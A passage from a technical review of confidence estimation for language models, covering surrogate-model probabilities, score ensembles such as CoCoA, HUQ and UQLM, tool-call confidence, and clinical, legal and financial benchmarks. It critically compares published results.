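The surrogate had a higher AUC than stated confidence on nine of the 12 datasets, but its average AUROC was higher by only 0.007. Whether the plain mixture is better than five-sample stated confidence also depends on which measure is used. AUC gives extra weight to mistakes among the most confident answers, because those mistakes count at almost every level of coverage. The best result, 84.6%, requires sampling GPT-4 five times, which loses much of the surrogate's cost advantage.

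The mixture is a weighted average of the two confidences, $(1-\alpha)C_{\text{target}}+\alpha C_{\text{surrogate}}$, with $\alpha=0.4$ for GPT-4. Shrivastava and colleagues appear to have chosen that weight on the test questions, which would slightly inflate the result, but most of the gain doesn't depend on the exact weight. GPT-4 used only eight different confidence values across all 12 datasets and stated 0.9 for half of the questions, so large groups of questions were tied. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.001 does little more than break those ties, and it already gave an AUC of 83.0%.

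The surrogate's probabilities alone were worse calibrated than GPT-4's stated confidence. The surrogate, Llama 2, got 59% of the questions right, so its probabilities tended to be too low for a more accurate model. On OpenbookQA, where GPT-4 got 94% right, the surrogate's ECE was 0.370. A developer who wants to show users a percentage would have to refit the surrogate's probabilities on graded answers from the target model.

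### Why another model's probabilities help

Llama 2's probabilities can serve as confidence estimates for GPT-4's answers, even though they contain no direct information about GPT-4's computations. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that this works because the same questions are hard for both models. Whether GPT-4 answered a question correctly had a correlation of 0.39 with whether Llama 2 70B did, but only 0.19 with whether Llama 2 13B did. The 70B model was also the better surrogate.

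In a broader test of shared difficulty, *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks, then compared their yes-or-no replies with their results. On the factual benchmarks, the models mostly agreed on which questions were harder, but differed in how hard a question had to be before they said no.

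The researchers then looked for self-knowledge beyond that shared scale. If models have it, one that says it can answer a question should do better on that question than one that says it can't. On general-knowledge questions from SQuAD, the average rank correlation was close to zero, at 0.037, and it vanished among models with similar accuracy. The correlation persisted on one mathematics benchmark, but mainly because reasoning models solved the problem before saying whether they could.

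Moran and Whiting also asked one model the same yes-or-no question 20 times and compared its share of yes replies with the average reply of all the models. The average predicted the model's correctness better in six of seven cases and tied in the other. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the average had an AUROC of 0.750, compared with 0.622 for the model's own replies. A single surrogate may not do as well, because averaging many models cancels some of their individual errors.

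These findings support the shared-difficulty explanation but also suggest a limit to it. On SQuAD, the shared confidence scale correlated at 0.59 with a similar scale of actual performance. Without the questions on which nearly all models agreed, the correlation fell to 0.23. Shared difficulty therefore mostly separates questions that almost every model gets right from those that almost none does. It is much less informative about questions that a strong target can answer but a weaker surrogate can't.

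The study also measured stated judgments, which may contain less model-specific knowledge than token probabilities. Llama 2 70B's probabilities had an AUROC of 0.738 on its own answers, 0.671 on Claude-v1.3's and 0.657 on GPT-4's. This drop is consistent with a surrogate capturing the difficulty of the question but missing part of the target's own uncertainty, although some of it may occur because Claude-v1.3's and GPT-4's errors are harder to predict with any score.

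### When the surrogate would have answered differently

Vashurin and colleagues object to using a proxy model's token probabilities on text that another model wrote. The proxy might have generated something quite different, so its probabilities give a biased picture of how well an uncertainty method works. They are criticizing an earlier benchmark that tested methods this way, but the problem also arises when people use a proxy to estimate a closed-weight model's uncertainty in practice.

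Suppose the target writes "Australia's capital is Canberra", while the surrogate would nearly always begin with "The". The surrogate gives the opening word a probability of 0.05 and "Canberra" 0.95. Even if every other token had a probability of 1, the sentence's probability would be only about 0.05, although both models favor the same answer. Scoring multiple-choice letters avoids this problem, as does using the probability of the surrogate's own answer. For free text, scoring only the tokens that carry the answer removes much of the problem.

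The choice of tokens cannot correct for differences in what the two models have learned. If the target has learned an obscure fact that the surrogate hasn't, the target's correct answer gets low confidence. If the surrogate has learned the fact and the target gets it wrong, the version that uses the surrogate's own answer gives the error high confidence, while the version that scores the target's answer can catch it. If both models have learned the same falsehood, both versions miss it.

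The surrogate did poorly on TruthfulQA, a dataset of common misconceptions. GPT-4 got 84% of the questions right and Llama 2 70B got 52%, the widest gap on any of the 12 datasets. The surrogate's AUROC was about 0.54, compared with 0.665 for GPT-4's stated confidence. But a large accuracy gap doesn't always make the surrogate worse than stated confidence. In conceptual physics, GPT-4 led by 23 points, yet the surrogate still ranked GPT-4's answers better.

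### Surrogates for tool calls

When a model acts as an agent, much of its output is tool calls, such as a database query or a request to issue a refund. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) tested surrogates, mainly Qwen3-32B, on such calls and on code. The surrogate receives the conversation, the tool descriptions and the proposed call, so it often has enough information to check the call.

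They compared several ways of reading its probabilities. The verdict asks whether the call is correct and takes the probability of "yes", much like P(True) with a different model as the judge. Value likelihood takes the probability of the call's argument values, such as a date or an account number. A third score compares that likelihood with what it would be without the user's request:

$$\text{PMI}=\log P(\text{values}\mid\text{full context})-\log P(\text{values}\mid\text{request withheld}).$$

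Suppose a user asks for a temperature in kelvin, and the surrogate gives "kelvin" and "celsius" a probability of 0.4 each. Value likelihood is then the same for the correct call and the wrong one. Without the request, the surrogate might give "kelvin" 0.01 and "celsius" 0.8. The PMI is then $\ln 40=3.7$ for "kelvin" and $\ln 0.5=-0.7$ for "celsius", so the value that the request supports scores higher than the common default.

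The table gives AUROCs for some of the tests. BFCL is a standard benchmark of tool calls. A dash means Zhao and colleagues could not compute the score for that kind of output.

| Test | Verdict | Value likelihood | PMI | Agent's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (interactive coding) | 0.894 | – | – | 0.788 |
| BFCL, standard tasks | 0.733 | 0.633 | – | 0.703 |
| BFCL, short structured calls | 0.711 | 0.549 | 0.714 | 0.636 |
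| NESTFUL (nested calls) | 0.594 | 0.643 | 0.554 | 0.620 |
| BFCL, required argument withheld | 0.517 | 0.573 | – | 0.528 |

The verdict works best when the whole action can be judged at once, and value likelihood is better when the risk lies in a single argument of a nested call. Across five datasets, the verdict beat the agent's stated confidence by an average of only 0.022. The study's most striking result is an AUROC of 0.825 against 0.598 on difficult programming problems, but it is based on only 139 solutions and used a much larger surrogate.

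A cleaner comparison takes both measures from the same model. On five of six datasets, when Qwen3-32B judged the same calls, the probability it assigned to its verdict had an AUROC 0.09 to 0.18 higher than the confidence it stated on a scale of 0 to 100. Much of a surrogate's value therefore seems to come from access to its probabilities, even when the surrogate is weaker than the target.

Agreement among five samples had an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.62 on the two closed agents, which repeated the same call in 94% to 96% of cases. The surrogate's likelihood scores reached 0.72 to 0.77. On two open models whose calls varied more, agreement reached 0.76 to 0.81, and the surrogate had no clear advantage. A developer can check how much an agent's calls vary by resampling a few dozen of them and counting how many change.

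Both closed agents came from one unnamed model family, so the result may not hold for other companies' models. A higher value likelihood also sometimes indicated a higher risk of error, because the surrogate assigned a higher likelihood to a generic wrong call than to an unusual correct one. The method needs no training, but it needs some graded calls to check that a high likelihood means a lower risk of error.

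## Combining several uncertainty scores

Combining a surrogate model's probabilities with GPT-4's stated confidence ranked GPT-4's answers better than either score did alone. Signals from a single model can also be worth combining if each carries some information about errors and they don't all fail on the same questions.

Suppose a model answers five questions and gets two of them, A and B, wrong. One uncertainty score is the doubt the model states, and the other is the disagreement among its sampled answers.

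| Answer | Correct? | Stated doubt | Disagreement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| B | No | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| C | Yes | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| D | Yes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| E | Yes | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

Stated doubt misses error B, and disagreement misses error A because the model mostly repeats that error. Each score correctly orders four of the six pairs of a wrong and a right answer, for an AUROC of 0.67, while their average orders all six correctly. Averaging would not have helped if both scores had missed B.

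A simple model shows how much the overlap matters. Let both scores be normally distributed with the same spread, and let each be one standard deviation higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones. Either score alone has an AUROC of 0.76. If $\rho$ is their correlation among answers of the same kind (all right or all wrong), their average has

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho}}\right),$$

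where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 0.84 for uncorrelated scores, 0.79 for a correlation of 0.5, and 0.76 again for a correlation of 1. Averaging a good score with pure noise of the same spread lowers its AUROC from 0.76 to 0.69, so adding a signal can do harm.

### Averages and regressions

Uncertainty scores come in different units, so most methods for combining them first put them on a common scale. Standard normalization subtracts a score's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which requires only ungraded answers, while calibration by isotonic regression requires graded ones. The system can then average the scaled scores or fit a linear model to weight them. Wang and Zhang consider these choices of scale and weights the main drawback of hybrid methods.

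Bakman and colleagues compared such ways of combining scores, using 100 graded answers to fit them. They combined all 19 methods on Llama-3-8B, and the 16 that don't need the model's internal states on GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the PRR.

| Combination | TriviaQA, Llama | TriviaQA, GPT | GSM8K, Llama | GSM8K, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Highest raw score | 0.09 | 0.66 | −0.02 | 0.49 |
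| Mean of raw scores | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Mean of normalized scores | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Linear model, normalized scores | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Linear model, calibrated scores | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Decision tree, calibrated scores | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

Averaging raw scores fails because the score with the widest range dominates. If one score runs from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 300, moving the second by 1% of its range changes the average more than moving the first across its entire range. The attention-based score is a sum over every token and attention head, so it probably supplied nearly all the highest raw values on Llama. It needs internal states, which GPT-4o-mini doesn't expose, and that would explain why taking the highest raw score hurt results much less on that model.

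Normalization puts the scores on the same scale but still weights every method equally. On arithmetic with Llama, the normalized mean scores 0.10 lower than the best single method, presumably because it includes methods that work poorly there. It also counts similar methods several times, since seven of the 19 measure agreement between outputs. A linear model can give weak or redundant scores less weight.

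A decision tree sorts answers into groups using a short series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether semantic entropy exceeds 0.8, and gives every answer in a group the same value. With 100 training examples, it can form either a few groups or many tiny, unreliable ones. A tree with two levels of tests produces at most four distinct values, so most answers are tied.

The linear model on calibrated scores averages 0.765 over the four columns, compared with 0.74 for the best single method in each column. Bakman and colleagues write that linear models consistently beat the best single method, but the two tie on TriviaQA with GPT-4o-mini.

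The 100 labels also exclude the data used to train two of the combined scores. LARS was trained on 18,000 graded answers and SAPLMA, the hidden-state probe, on 13,000, including answers from both test datasets. Without these two, the best single PRR on Llama drops to 0.68 on TriviaQA and 0.59 on GSM8K, while the linear model on calibrated scores reaches 0.73 and 0.61. The plain mean of calibrated scores does about as well, at 0.75 and 0.60. On GPT-4o-mini, the normalized mean beats the best remaining single method by 0.08 on TriviaQA, but no combination beats that method on GSM8K.

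### Mixing ranks with HUQ

HUQ (hybrid uncertainty quantification) avoids the problem of units by using ranks. It combines a likelihood score $U_A$ with a density score $U_E$, such as Mahalanobis distance, and treats familiar and unfamiliar cases differently. *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025), which restates the method, gives the formula as

$$U_{\text{HUQ}}(x)=\begin{cases}R(U_A(x),D_{\text{ID}}) & \text{familiar and clear}\\ R(U_A(x),D) & \text{familiar but ambiguous}\\ (1-\alpha)R(U_E(x),D)+\alpha R(U_A(x),D) & \text{unfamiliar.}\end{cases}$$

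$R$ is the rank of a score within a reference set. $D$ is the full set, and $D_{\text{ID}}$ is its familiar part, the cases with low density scores. A familiar case counts as ambiguous if its likelihood score is high. The developer chooses the weight $\alpha$ using validation data.

If 600 of the 1,000 reference cases are familiar, a familiar and clear case can't rank above 600. An unfamiliar case that ranks 900th by distance and 300th by likelihood scores 600 if $\alpha$ is 0.5.

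LM-Polygraph's results fit the theory. On Stable LM, HUQ-MD's clear improvement over MSP came on arithmetic, the only question-answering task where Mahalanobis distance ranked answers better than chance.

### Multiplying likelihood by disagreement with CoCoA

CoCoA, short for "confidence and consistency-based approaches", needs no weights. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk*, multiply the uncertainty of the answer given, $y^*$, by its average dissimilarity to $M$ other samples:

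$$U_{\text{CoCoA}}=u(y^*\mid x)\cdot\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(1-s(y^*,y^{(i)})\bigr).$$

Here $u$ is a likelihood score, such as $1-P(y^*\mid x)$ or $-\log P(y^*\mid x)$, and $s$ is a similarity between 0 and 1.

CoCoA's formula, like MSP's, comes from treating uncertainty as an expected loss. If the loss for answering $y$ when the model might have answered $y'$ is $1-s(y,y')$, instead of 1 for any difference, the expected loss is the average dissimilarity. CoCoA multiplies that loss by $u(y\mid x)$. This derivation gives the product a clear meaning, but it doesn't show that this is the right loss.

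Suppose a model answers "Canberra" with probability 0.4, and most of its other samples reword the same answer, so their average dissimilarity to it is 0.1. CoCoA multiplies the MSP uncertainty, $1-0.4=0.6$, by this dissimilarity, which gives $0.6\times0.1=0.06$. On another question the model answers "Istanbul" with probability 0.7 and names a different city the rest of the time, so the average dissimilarity is 0.3 and CoCoA gives $0.3\times0.3=0.09$. MSP ranks the Canberra answer as riskier, while CoCoA ranks the Istanbul answer as riskier because the Canberra samples mostly agree in meaning. If every sample repeats the same mistake, however, CoCoA's score is zero whatever the likelihood score.

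The researchers tested base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B on LM-Polygraph's seven standard datasets. The table gives the PRR averaged over the three models. The researchers computed the PRR only up to the point where the system has rejected half of the answers, so the figures aren't comparable with LM-Polygraph's.

| Method | Question answering | Translation | Summarization |
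|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Average dissimilarity | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| SAR | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| CoCoA with MSP | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| CoCoA Light with MSP | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

CoCoA beat both of the scores it combines in all nine combinations of model and task. Its average lead over the better score was 0.02 on question answering, 0.10 on translation and 0.05 on summarization. A system that already draws samples can get these gains with hardly any extra computation, since it only has to add the answer's own probability. A system that now uses only MSP would have to start drawing samples, and on question answering it would gain just 0.04.

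On summarization, sampling-based scores did worse than MSP in the CoCoA study but easily beat it in LM-Polygraph. The two studies used different models, and the CoCoA study graded each summary by its agreement with the source article. A developer who doesn't know which result will apply has good reason to use both kinds of score.

Adding the two scores worked less well than multiplying them. Vashurin and colleagues attribute this to the sum underemphasizing how the scores interact, but their difference in scale may be enough to explain it. The negative log-probability of a summary can easily reach 30, while average dissimilarity can't exceed 1, so dissimilarity barely affects the sum. Multiplication avoids this problem because rescaling either factor leaves the ranking unchanged.

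CoCoA Light replaces the samples with a small neural network that predicts average dissimilarity from the model's hidden states. Training the network requires samples but no graded answers, and the method scores only 0.01 to 0.02 lower than the sampling version on average. Because it is a type of probe, developers should check it on new kinds of questions before relying on it.

### Tuned ensembles

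UQLM is an open-source library of uncertainty scores that includes a tunable ensemble. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, define its confidence as a weighted average,

$$\hat s=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k s_k,\qquad w_k\geq 0,\quad \sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k=1,$$

and search for the weights with the highest AUROC on graded answers. Users without labels can set the weights themselves or, as *UQLM* (2025) explains, use a ready-made combination of exact agreement between samples, lack of contradiction between them, and the model's judgment of its own answer. This is the BSDetector method.

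Bouchard and Chauhan tested the tuned version on 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks, with 15 extra answers per question. On Gemini 1.0 Pro, it ranked first or second by AUROC on four of the six. They also tuned it for F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that were flagged correctly) and recall (the share of answers needing a flag that got one). On F1, it beat the best single score only on GSM8K (0.62 against 0.58), lost on the trivia dataset PopQA (0.49 against 0.53), and came within 0.01 on the rest. Its main advantage was consistency, since the best single score changed from one benchmark to the next.

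A larger study, *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, August 2026), found clearer gains. It tested four commercial models from Google and OpenAI on short answers, code and single claims in long texts. It compared the weighted average with logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting, the last two of which combine many decision trees. The best ensemble beat the best single score in 30 of 32 combinations of model and dataset. For the 20 combinations with short answers, the average gain in AUROC was 0.03. CoCoA was never the best single score in this study.

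The same 20 combinations can be used to test whether scores need to make different errors for an ensemble to help. An ensemble of six scores computed from one answer's token probabilities improved on the best of them by an average of only 0.007. These scores summarize the same numbers, so they tend to be wrong on the same answers. Ensembles of black-box scores, which compare samples in several ways, improved on their best member by 0.028.

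Small differences between these groups of scores are unreliable. On the question-answering dataset HotpotQA with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best score in the full set has an AUROC of 0.818, while the best black-box score has 0.828. The full set includes the black-box scores, so the two figures can't come from exactly the same answers.

Logistic regression was the best all-round choice and often stopped improving after 100 to 200 graded answers. In the 2025 study, it had done worse than most single scores. The later version limits the size of the weights and chooses that limit by cross-validation, which may explain some of the difference. Random forests needed 300 to 500 graded answers but sometimes did better, with an AUROC of 0.90 on one mathematics dataset where the weighted average levelled off between 0.80 and 0.86. A forest averages many trees trained on different samples of the data, which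 reduces the errors and ties that made the single tree perform badly in Bakman and colleagues' test.

The best ensemble also had an ECE of at most 0.06 in every combination. When Chauhan and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another from the same field, AUROC fell by at most 0.03, but they didn't test transfer between fields.

### Stated confidence with a second signal

Each extra sample from a reasoning model requires another long chain of reasoning. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested a hybrid score on three open reasoning models and 17 tasks. The score is the equal-weighted average of the share of samples that give the majority answer and the average confidence stated in those samples. The table gives AUROCs averaged over models and tasks.

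| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Other science and technical | Humanities and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 2 | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Hybrid | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Hybrid | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

The hybrid with two samples beats either signal alone with eight samples in all three averages, using a quarter of the generation compute. On individual tasks, however, one of the eight-sample signals beats the two-sample hybrid in competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law. On the other two mathematics datasets, the hybrid's lead over eight-sample stated confidence is less than 0.01. The number of samples can also change the majority answer, so comparisons with equal numbers of samples are easier to interpret.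 When the hybrid and the individual signals all use eight samples, the hybrid still leads by 0.04 to 0.07.

Del and colleagues found that the gain was largest where the two signals had the lowest rank correlation, with few samples and in mathematics. With two samples, agreement can only be 0.5 or 1, so most answers are tied and stated confidence can rank the tied answers. This probably also explains why the exact weighting hardly mattered as long as both signals had some weight. The surrogate mixture for GPT-4 behaved the same way.

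The SELFDOUBT score of Pandey and colleagues needs only one sample. It divides the number of hedging phrases in the reasoning by one plus the number of checking phrases, reverses the sign, and adds the normalized result to normalized stated confidence. Its AUROC averaged 0.790 over seven models and three datasets, compared with 0.751 for the phrase ratio alone and 0.745 for stated confidence alone. Combining stated confidence with reasoning length gave 0.775, which was not significantly different from SELFDOUBT in statistical tests. In the runs where stated confidence was weak, mainly on Qwen3 4B, the phrase ratio did better alone than when combined with stated confidence.

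### Choosing the best score after the fact

Most of these studies compare an ensemble with whichever single score did best on the test answers. A developer can't know in advance which score that will be, so Chauhan and colleagues call the baseline optimistic and expect the real advantage of ensembles to be at least as large as the measured one. But they also report the best of four ensembles for each combination, which gives the ensembles some of the same benefit of hindsight. A fair test would use training data to choose both the single score and the ensemble recipe.

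Finding the best single score takes graded answers, just as fitting an ensemble does, so the need for labels is a weak reason to avoid ensembles. With a small sample, it can also be easy to pick the wrong score. If 30 of 100 graded answers are wrong, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.05, which is more than the typical gain from an ensemble. A regularized regression on the same 100 answers uses several scores, so it depends less on any one of them.

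The extra computation is harder to justify for a system that doesn't already draw samples. Chauhan and colleagues' ensembles use ten extra answers per question, and the version limited to one answer gained almost nothing. None of these tests includes Clustered Self-Assessment, which works with only two extra answers and no labels.

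## Tests in medicine, law and finance

Hospitals, law firms and banks that want to filter a model's answers face problems that are mostly absent from trivia benchmarks. Specialist vocabulary makes it harder to compare meanings. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" share no words but mean the same thing, while "pneumonia" and "possible pneumonia" look almost alike but may call for different treatment. *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark of clinical text, reports that models tend to turn hedged statements into definite ones, even when prompted to preserve the uncertainty. A grader that checks only whether the right condition appears would not detect this change.

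Professionals also need reasons with their answers, and token probabilities are a weaker measure of uncertainty for long answers. Labels are scarce because experts have to do the grading. Some errors also do far more harm than others. If a review takes $c$ minutes and a missed error takes $k$ minutes to put right, a review saves time on average when the probability of an error is above $c/k$. For a five-minute review, the threshold is 5% if the error would take 100 minutes to put right and 50% if it would take ten. This rule requires calibrated probabilities as well as a good ranking of answers by uncertainty.

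### Clinical exam questions

The broadest medical comparison is *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025), which used 1,810 four-option multiple-choice exam questions. Each of six common specialties, such as cardiology, supplied 145 questions, and the other 940 came from five fields that benchmarks rarely cover, such as occupational therapy. It tested ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Six were general models, two were reasoning models, and two had extra training on biomedical text.

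The researchers compared the likelihood of the greedy answer, the average token probability, the confidence the model stated in a second turn, and semantic entropy from ten samples. Semantic entropy did best overall on both discrimination and calibration, and likelihood did poorly on both. Earlier medical tests had similar results. Testoni and Calixto report that Savage and colleagues (2025) found that agreement between samples beat other scores on diagnosis and treatment questions, though its calibration was still unsatisfactory, and that Gao and colleagues (2025) argued that signals such as token entropy are poorly suited to diagnosis. Both groups used a few models that are now old.

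Aichberger and colleagues found the opposite on general questions, where likelihood had the best average. But the two scores in the medical test were computed from different text. The prompt asked each model to begin with the letter of its chosen option and then give a concise answer. Semantic entropy was computed from the letters alone, while likelihood was the product of the probabilities of every token in the response.

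Wordier responses therefore score as riskier on likelihood even when the model gives the answer letter the same probability. The study doesn't test the letter's probability alone, which is an obvious baseline because the letter came first, and a similar score did well on MMLU in LM-Polygraph. The reversal may come from the answer format and have little to do with medicine.

The researchers also shuffled the options before each sample. A model that always picks the first option will then give different answers across samples, which raises its semantic entropy. A score computed from a single response can't detect this weakness.

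"Semantic entropy" has a narrower meaning in these tests than in work on free text, because there is no clustering by meaning. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026), a study of clinical questions about images, also computes it from the share of samples that choose each option. So does *Calibrated?* (2026), which describes semantic entropy as the most consistently calibrated method in clinical question answering and converts it to a confidence with

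$$c=1-\frac{H}{\ln 4},$$

where $H$ is the entropy over the four options. If eight of ten samples choose B and two choose C, $H$ is 0.50 and the confidence is 0.64. If the samples split evenly over all four options, the confidence is zero, although a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. Nothing in the formula ties these numbers to accuracy, so good calibration on one exam gives no assurance of good calibration on another.

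### Models and specialties

The table gives results for semantic entropy with samples drawn at temperature 1.

| Model | Type | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | General | 0.422 | 0.868 | 0.101 |
| Mistral 7B | General | 0.474 | 0.665 | 0.078 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 0.583 | 0.806 | 0.048 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama 3 8B | Biomedical | 0.666 | 0.781 | 0.030 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | General | 0.784 | 0.873 | 0.040 |
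| OpenBioLLM 70B | Biomedical | 0.699 | 0.856 | 0.093 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | Reasoning | 0.767 | 0.898 | 0.119 |
| s1.1 32B | Reasoning | 0.837 | 0.852 | 0.081 |

Biomedical training did not improve AUROC at either size. The smallest model's AUROC was about as high as those of the 70B models, although it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. It had the highest AUROC of all the models in the study's main runs, at temperature 0.6, but the third highest at temperature 1.

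Testoni and Calixto emphasize that uncertainty scores work better in some specialties than in others. For GPT-4.1, the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.90 in cardiology and 0.75 in gastroenterology. But GPT-4.1 made only about 15 errors in each specialty, so each AUROC has a standard error of 0.05 to 0.08, and the gap could easily be chance. The case for choosing a method by specialty will stay weak until someone tests many more questions in each.

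The results for speech-language pathology look wrong. Every model's accuracy there was between 27% and 35%, barely above guessing. For GPT-4.1, the study reports an accuracy of 31%, an AUROC of 0.50, and an ECE and Brier score that average only 0.016. These figures can't all be correct for the same set of answers, because an average that low requires high confidence in most of the right answers and low confidence in most of the wrong ones, which would put the AUROC well above 0.5.

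The evidence for differences between question types is stronger for accuracy than for uncertainty. Questions about procedures and operations were among the hardest, and only OpenBioLLM scored above 70% on them. Definitions were the easiest for nearly every model. Models also tended to be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on the harder types.

### Hesitation in the reasoning

In one of the study's examples, DeepSeek-R1 has to choose the most likely heart murmur in a young man with sudden, tearing chest pain. It reasons that a diastolic murmur would fit, wrongly concludes that none of the options is diastolic (option B is), and settles on a systolic one. Its final answer shows no sign of this hesitation. The researchers computed token probabilities only on the final answer, having found that more reliable, so the hesitation could not affect those scores.

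They therefore tried three counts from the reasoning: its length in tokens, the number of questions it contains, and the number of times "Wait" appears. They combined the counts with a linear regression trained on 40% of the medical questions. On the other 60%, the regression came close to semantic entropy for both reasoning models on the common specialties, without extra samples. On the less common specialties, it worked for DeepSeek-R1 but brought little improvement for s1.1.

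The fitted weights suggest that the regression needs new labels for each model. More uses of "Wait" predicted a wrong answer for DeepSeek-R1 and a right one for s1.1. Only longer reasoning clearly predicted a wrong answer for both.

### Returning several options

A system can return every option that remains plausible instead of attaching a score to one answer. Conformal prediction determines how many options to keep so that the set contains the right answer at a target rate, here 90%. Testoni and Calixto sampled 20 answers to each of 320 calibration questions per common specialty and recorded the share that were correct. They then found the minimum share that would have kept the right option about 90% of the time, and used it as the cutoff for the test questions.

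The minimum share of samples an answer needed to be returned was 35% for Llama 3.1 70B and 25% for DeepSeek-R1. If 12 of 20 samples choose A, six choose B and two choose C, the Llama rule returns only A, while the DeepSeek rule returns A and B.

| Model | Sets containing the right answer | Average options per set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.5% | 1.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 93.8% | 1.18 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 90.1% | 1.40 |

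Llama missed the target by 4.5 points, while chance would typically account for about one. The method guarantees 90% only if the calibration questions resemble the test questions, and for this model they evidently differed, even though both came from the same exam collection. The difference would be much larger if a hospital calibrated the system on exam questions and then used it on its own patients.

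### Free text and medical records

Recent studies have begun to use questions that don't come from exams. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) includes emrQA, a set of questions about electronic medical records with free-text answers, and compares semantic entropy and self-consistency with scores that need only one generation. This dataset is a more natural test of semantic entropy than a multiple-choice exam, where agreement between answers can be measured by counting option letters.

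*Reverse Probing* (2026) found no existing method designed for clinical summaries, so it adapted eight general ones. The summaries had already been written, so there was no model to sample from in the usual way. For semantic entropy, the researchers instead asked a model to explain each sentence ten times and measured how much the explanations differed. This can detect unclear sentences, but a clear sentence such as "The patient has no known allergies" may still be false. A poor result for this version would be weak evidence of how well semantic entropy works on summaries that the model writes itself.

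### The Reasoning Model Confidence Benchmark

Researchers have tested these methods much less in law and finance. The main evidence comes from *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, January 2026). Its benchmark contains 347,496 graded reasoning traces from six open models with 4 to 33 billion parameters. The researchers trained estimators on 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets and tested them on six other datasets, so every result measures transfer to new data, where trained probes often do badly.

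| Field | Training dataset | Test dataset | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | MedQA | MedMCQA | 6,150 |
| Law | LEXam | LegalBench | 21,167 |
| Finance | TAT-QA | FinQA | 1,138 |
| Mathematics | GSM8K | MATH | 5,000 |
| General reasoning | Six datasets | MMLU-Pro and BBH | 18,496 |

Most of the estimators divide the reasoning into chunks at phrases such as "wait" or "alternatively", which often mark a change of direction. The next table shows results for some of them, averaged over the six models and six test datasets.

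| What the estimator uses | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the whole response (ETTIN) | 0.672 | 0.160 |
| Text plus the structure of the chunks (ETTIN-HGA) | 0.670 | 0.148 |
| Hidden states in a graph with logical and semantic links | 0.656 | 0.175 |
| Hidden states in a graph that follows the order of the chunks | 0.653 | 0.150 |
| Hidden states read as a plain sequence | 0.653 | 0.165 |
| Token-probability statistics for each chunk | 0.644 | 0.174 |
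| Hidden state at the end of the question, P(IK) | 0.612 | 0.167 |
| Stated confidence | 0.603 | 0.279 |

ETTIN has the best AUROC and ETTIN-HGA the best ECE, but their AUROCs differ by only 0.002, while each method's AUROC varies by 0.03 to 0.04 from model to model. A developer could therefore choose ETTIN-HGA and lose practically nothing. Khanmohammadi and colleagues nevertheless conclude from these results that there is a persistent trade-off between discrimination and calibration.

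Their other main conclusion has better support. The elaborate graph model's AUROC is only 0.003 higher than that of a simple convolution over the sequence of hidden states, and its ECE is worse. Even P(IK), which uses only the question, gets about two-thirds of the way from chance to the best result, so these estimators may mostly detect which questions are hard.

The benchmark leaves out sampling-based methods because each sample takes a lot of compute when the reasoning is long. It also tests estimators trained on token statistics but not plain sequence probability or perplexity. It therefore can't show whether semantic entropy, which led on the clinical exams, would lead here too, or whether any trained estimator beats an untrained score.

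The legal and financial tests are also narrower than their names suggest. One task on international citizenship law makes up 44% of the LegalBench questions, and another on housing problems makes up 21%. Both tasks have yes-or-no answers. The legal training questions, by contrast, come from law exams. Some have open answers, and nearly half concern Swiss law.

FinQA questions require calculations from company reports. Qwen3 8B got 66% right on TAT-QA, the financial training set, but only 37% on FinQA. An estimator that predicted 66% accuracy on FinQA as well would be overconfident by 29 points. Magistral got only 3% of FinQA and 4% of MATH right, while the other five models got 84% to 94% of MATH right. The researchers ran Magistral with a strong penalty on repeated tokens, which may have spoiled its answers because arithmetic requires repeating numbers.

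### Why MedMCQA looked so hard to calibrate

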